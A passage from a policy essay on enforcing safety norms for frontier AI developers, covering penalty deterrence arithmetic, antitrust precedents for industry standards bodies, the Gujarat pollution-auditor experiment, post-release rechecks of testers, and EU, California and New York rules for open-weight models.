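In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) similarly argues from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose an authority requires an outside test before release, and a member would gain $50 million by releasing early without one. The authority has a 50% chance of detecting the breach. Its only penalty is expulsion, which would cost the member $10 million in lost benefits and reputation. The expected penalty is therefore $5 million, so the member gains $45 million on average by breaking the rule.

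To deter this member, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, because half of that equals the $50 million gain. The required penalty depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $10 million expulsion | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | More than $500 million |
| 50% | $5 million | More than $100 million |
| 100% | $10 million | More than $50 million |

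The authority can improve detection by making members publish the test report before the weights, which would expose anyone who skipped the test. A member that gave the tester a weaker model or left out the most worrying results would be much harder to detect. But even perfect detection wouldn't be enough to deter violations here, because a member would lose only a fifth as much from expulsion as it gains from the violation.

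Expulsion would be a far stronger penalty if developers needed membership to do business. If a developer had $1 billion of business that depended on membership, even a 10% chance of losing it would cost $100 million on average, twice the $50 million gain from the violation. The threat of expulsion lets FINRA deter large firms with fines that are small relative to their revenue. In this example, a fine the size of its $57 million penalty against Robinhood would be enough on its own only if detection were at least 88% likely.

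Without a law, each member could pay a deposit that it would lose after a serious breach. A deposit of $120 million would deter the developer in this example, and OpenAI or Google could afford it. A start-up might not be able to, so a flat deposit would keep out some of the open developers that already distrust the plan. Linking the deposit to a company's revenue would reduce this problem. The authority would also have to show that the sum was reasonable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the expected harm.

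Members could instead try to reduce the gain from cheating. If one member broke a waiting period, the rules could let the others release their own models at once, so the violator would have less time without competition. But this would put more untested models into circulation, and nobody could recall open weights after the dispute.

The members would also have to be willing to expel a violator. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only members and shared the costs equally, expelling one would cost the authority a third of its income. The other two would also lose their influence over the expelled company. An independent panel with its own budget would be more likely to expel a member, and could start with smaller penalties, such as publishing its findings.

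### When rivals agree to hold back

Penalties also create a legal risk for the members. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by their overall effect on competition. A private plaintiff that wins normally collects three times its losses, and the government can sue too.

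Developers would probably defend an agreed delay by saying it makes the public safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself harmful, and that only Congress can make such an exception.

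Seven developers that agreed to publish nothing before March would be in a similar position, because they would be arguing that competition to release models is dangerous. That may be true, but it is a poor defence under this ruling. The outside-tester rule would be easier to defend, because each developer could still decide when to test and release its model, and buyers would learn more about the models. The Court accepted in the same case that professional norms can sometimes promote competition.

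Hosts that jointly refused to list a model would face a different precedent. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a nonmember securities dealer in Dallas. It gave Silver no notice or hearing and refused to explain why. His business suffered, and the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had violated antitrust law. Federal law allowed the exchange to regulate its members, but this didn't excuse a collective boycott without fair procedures.

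The Court narrowed this approach in 1985, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*. A buying cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing, and the Court held that this was not automatically illegal. Such an expulsion is much more suspect if the group dominates the market or controls something that competitors need. A small group of hosts might therefore be safe, but a group that included Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies would have to be careful. A host that decides on its own not to list a model faces much less legal risk, because companies can generally choose whom they deal with.

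A standards body can also be liable for the actions of its volunteers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel had developed a new safety device for boilers. An executive at its main competitor, who was also vice-chair of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code, helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The committee's chair wrote a reply suggesting they were unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

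A jury awarded Hydrolevel $3.3 million in damages, before the tripling that antitrust law requires. The Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court thought that liability would encourage such bodies to supervise their volunteers. An AI authority would run the same risk if an OpenAI engineer helped write its opinion that a rival's open model broke the rules.

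### What the law protects, and what it leaves open

Under antitrust law, courts usually weigh a product standard's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. The law also lets companies lobby jointly for a safety law, but under *Allied Tube* this protection doesn't cover packing a private standards body's vote with supporters.

Congress added further protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a qualifying body's standards work, including its use of a standard to assess products. To qualify, a body needs an open process, a balance of interests, fair procedures, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. If it notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in time, it faces single damages instead of triple. The Act protects the body but not the companies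 that take part in it, and excludes agreements to fix prices or divide markets.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify for the Act's protection if three companies controlled it and open developers had no vote. Opening up its membership would give it legal protection as well as legitimacy. Even then, the Act would probably cover writing a test and assessing models with it more clearly than it would cover a separate agreement among members to delay their releases.

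FINRA has stronger protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law, largely because the SEC had direct power over them. Ordinary competitors that fixed prices this way would be breaking the law. An unsupervised AI authority couldn't claim this immunity.

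AI companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety, and the September accord partly addresses this. Austin reports that the accord approves regular meetings at which companies "establish standards and best practices", and says it looks like a "soft antitrust waiver". But the accord is not a law, so even if the administration chose not to sue the signatories, a rival such as Cohere, a state attorney general or a later administration still could. The morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman revealed an investigation into several of the signatories.

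No American court appears to have ruled on an agreement between AI developers to delay a model for safety. The authority could reduce this uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, but it would show the members which parts of their plan worried the government before they spent money on it. A favourable answer would be more likely if each developer set its own release date and the authority gave reasons and a hearing before expelling anyone.

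## What outside checks and laws give a norm force?

An authority can punish a developer only if it has reliable test reports. Under the outside-tester rule, the developer would normally choose and pay the tester, so a tester that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Factory inspections have the same conflict of interest, and a large experiment in India tested a way to reduce it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

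Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the plant's emissions and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The rules included sensible safeguards. For example, auditors couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

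*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system was largely corrupt. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) per audit, usually less than it cost to take and analyse the samples. Some auditors were evidently making up their readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

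Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but the repeat checks found 59% of them over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

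Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

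The lottery makes this much stronger evidence than comparing companies that chose to join a programme with those that didn't. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Part of the fall in pollution comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect by a third to a half. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people repeating the checks might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

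### Checking the checker after release

An AI consortium could copy most of this system. Members would pay into a pool, and the consortium would randomly choose a tester for each model from a list of qualified organisations. If members released 12 highly capable models a year and each test cost $500,000, the pool would need $6 million, which is twice the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue in 2025.

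Repeat checks would be easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions change from day to day and two honest readings can differ. Published weights stay the same, so anyone with enough hardware can download them and repeat the test. The first tester could also record a digital fingerprint of the files it examined, which is a short code that changes if the files are altered. If the published weights had a different fingerprint, everyone would know that the developer hadn't released the model it submitted.

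The consortium should probably recheck every release. With a 20% chance of a recheck, a tester that falsified one report would go undetected 80% of the time, and one that falsified five would go undetected 33% of the time (0.8^5). Gujarat's regulator oversees thousands of plants, so it has to recheck a sample, but a consortium would have only a few important releases each year.

A second tester may find more danger because it tried harder, which doesn't prove that the first was dishonest. OpenAI wants outside evaluations to disclose which system the testers examined, what tools and resources they had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. With these details, a second tester could repeat the first test before trying anything new. A consortium could then base an accuracy bonus on the repeated part alone.

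Choosing testers by lot would be harder for AI models than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a model for dangerous biology or hacking skills, and the developer would have to trust whichever one it drew with unreleased weights. But even a lottery among three or four testers would stop the developer from picking the most lenient.

Rechecks after release come too late to stop a dangerous model, but they can deter testers from writing false reports if someone punishes those who do. Testers would also need an agreed limit to apply. Gujarat's auditors had one, at 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre, but AI companies have no common limit for dangerous abilities.

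### Criteria from the Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, which started at the Linux Foundation in June 2026, could give testers common criteria. International standards often state requirements too generally for an assessor to check. A standard might require a developer to manage risk throughout a model's life, and an Appia specification would describe the evidence the developer has to show. The Linux Foundation divides the specifications into two layers, one for what is required and one for how to evaluate it.

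The Appia Foundation says its members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. Of its 13 founders, four supply models, platforms or chips (Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), six are companies that use AI, such as Siemens and Mastercard, two test or certify AI systems, and one insures them. The suppliers make up 31% of the founders, just within ANSI's customary one-third limit for any one interest on safety standards. But none of the founders represents the public. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but the board may have no vote.

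The certifiers have their own commercial interest. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a founding member that tests and certifies products, told potential clients that the specifications would strengthen each of its services. A certifier may prefer criteria that require more assessments. This partly offsets the interest of developers, who may prefer criteria that their models already meet, but neither interest is the same as the public's.

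Appia's specifications let companies pass evidence down the supply chain. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software company that built it on a downloaded model. The model's developer shows that the model meets the relevant criteria. The software company passes that evidence on and adds its own about the assistant, so the hospital only has to provide evidence about how it uses the product. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it is risky with open weights. If the software company fine-tuned the model, it may have unintentionally weakened the model's refusals, and the developer's test results would no longer apply. The specifications should tie each result to the fingerprint of the exact files tested.

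Appia has not announced any requirement for developers, including its own members, to undergo an assessment. It hasn't decided whether to run certification schemes itself, and it stresses that meeting its criteria doesn't make a company compliant with the law. A developer would need an assessment only if a customer, an insurer or a legislator demanded evidence of one. Armilla AI, the insurer among Appia's founders, expects shared criteria to make AI systems easier to insure, but meeting them is not yet a condition of cover.

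### What EU law asks of open models

*Article 53* of the European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers don't have to provide the first two. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition because they don't include publishing the training code. But a licence that forbids certain uses would probably not qualify, so a developer that tries to restrict misuse through its licence may face more paperwork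 than one that doesn't.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open-source licence doesn't excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. Its developer must evaluate it (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

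| Model sold or published in the EU | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Risk evaluation and reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source licence, no systemic risk | No | Yes | No |
| Open weights under a restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is roughly 3.6 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released a year later, was one of the best open models of its time. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion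 for each token and was trained on a similar amount of data, so its estimate is about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. For efficient open-weight models, this power may matter more than the threshold. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the guidance for only 5 to 15 companies. The threshold can cover too few models or too many because the amount of computation is an increasingly poor measure of danger.

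People who alter a downloaded model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. Before release, the original developer therefore has to deal with the risk that others will remove the refusals.

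### The Code of Practice

The guidance these experts drafted is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They wrote it over nine months with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted the Code as a way to prove compliance with the AI Act, according to its *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This gives a jointly written document legal weight that no consortium's guidance has.

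The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Each signatory must write a safety framework that defines the level of risk it will accept, and must finalise it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before release and report to the EU's AI Office on what it did. If it changes its framework, it must explain how and why. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised similar frameworks but had no regulator to report to. Under the Code, companies still propose their own limits but must justify them to the AI Office.

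Several of the chapter's measures directly affect open-weight models. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model. Suggested precautions include holding back the weights at first. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. This is close to the outside-tester rule, but the developer can still choose and pay the evaluator, as in Gujarat's old system.

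### Who signed, and what refusing means

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission now lists 21 companies that accept all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach". No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

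Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta had a reasonable point about uncertainty, because regulators had not yet shown how they would interpret terms such as acceptable risk. But Meta was also the Western company best known for open weights, so it would have found the Code's requirement for safeguards that survive fine-tuning especially hard to meet.

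A company can avoid a consortium's rules by not joining, but one that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way. This also applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. A foreign developer whose open model poses systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, but collecting a fine from a company with no European business could be difficult.

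Signing has practical benefits too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These are the kind of selective incentives Olson thought large groups needed, except that a regulator provides them. Lighter scrutiny makes sense only if signatories behave better. In the American chemical industry, members of the self-regulation programme received fewer safety inspections even though the programme didn't reduce their pollution.

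### Would the fines deter anyone?

The AI Office could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, require a developer to reduce its risks, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations, including of the source code. The planned industry authority lacks powers much like these.

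The size of the fine still matters. Suppose a developer would gain €50 million by releasing a model early without the required assessment. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for the maximum fine to deter the developer.

| Worldwide yearly turnover | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| €1 billion | €30 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
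| €5 billion | €150 million | More than 33% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | More than 3.3% |

The law is therefore a strong deterrent for a company like Google and a weaker one for a start-up that publishes open weights, though the start-up would usually gain less from an early release. The AI Office can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, which would stop European customers from using a closed model. If the model were open, withdrawal would remove the official download and probably lead businesses to stop using it, but existing copies would keep working.

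The AI Office also needs enough staff to find violations. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They pointed to Britain's AISI, which has no law to enforce but recruits leading specialists by paying well above normal government salaries. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists some outside help: a panel of 60 independent experts, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on somebody else's model. A business that downloaded an open model and found errors in the model's safety report could use that last channel.

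### Harmonised standards and the companies that write them

Under Article 53, developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard replaces it. The Commission requests such a standard, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways but must prove that their method is adequate. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

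This makes a seat on the drafting committee valuable to a large developer. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run the joint committee on AI. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The companies' interests often conflict, and some of them buy AI systems instead of selling them, so this share doesn't prove that industry has captured the committee.

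The standards bodies defend their process as open and based on consensus, with experts taking part through national delegations. In December 2022, EU legislators strengthened the role of those delegations by allowing only representatives of national standards bodies to take the key decisions on standards the Commission has requested, such as whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the finished text. The change mattered most for a third body, ETSI, where companies had been voting directly.

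Reserving votes for national bodies prevents a company from buying a decisive vote, but it doesn't control who writes the draft or who influences each country's position. Only national bodies could vote on Office Open XML too, but Microsoft's partners joined Sweden's committee shortly before it voted. As a further safeguard, the Commission can refuse to give legal effect to an inadequate standard.

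The committee's original task was to write standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. That task didn't cover general-purpose models, so the Code remains the main way for open-weight developers to comply. A consortium that agreed on a good test for fine-tuned models could offer it as a starting point for a future standard.

### California and New York

American states instead let developers write their own safety policies and then hold them to what they wrote. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The state's attorney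 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for open source. It treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing weights. Before or at release, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

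California's thresholds for training computation and revenue leave out many open-weight developers. Kimi K2's estimated training computation was about 3% of the state's threshold, and many start-ups earn far less than $500 million. The law would apply mainly to companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, and only when they publish very large models.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it was due to take effect at the start of 2027. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, the fines are small compared with the possible gain from an early release. A public lawsuit might cost a company more in lost customers than the fine would.

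Holding companies to their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will commission an outside test before every open release" takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer policy avoids. By mid-2026, several leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

A consortium could counter this by requiring every member to copy the outside-tester rule, word for word, into its published framework, so that no member would take on more legal risk than the others by being specific. If a large developer published weights without the report, California's attorney general could sue it, even if the consortium was unwilling to expel one of its biggest funders. The developer could still remove the rule from its framework, but would have to explain why publicly.
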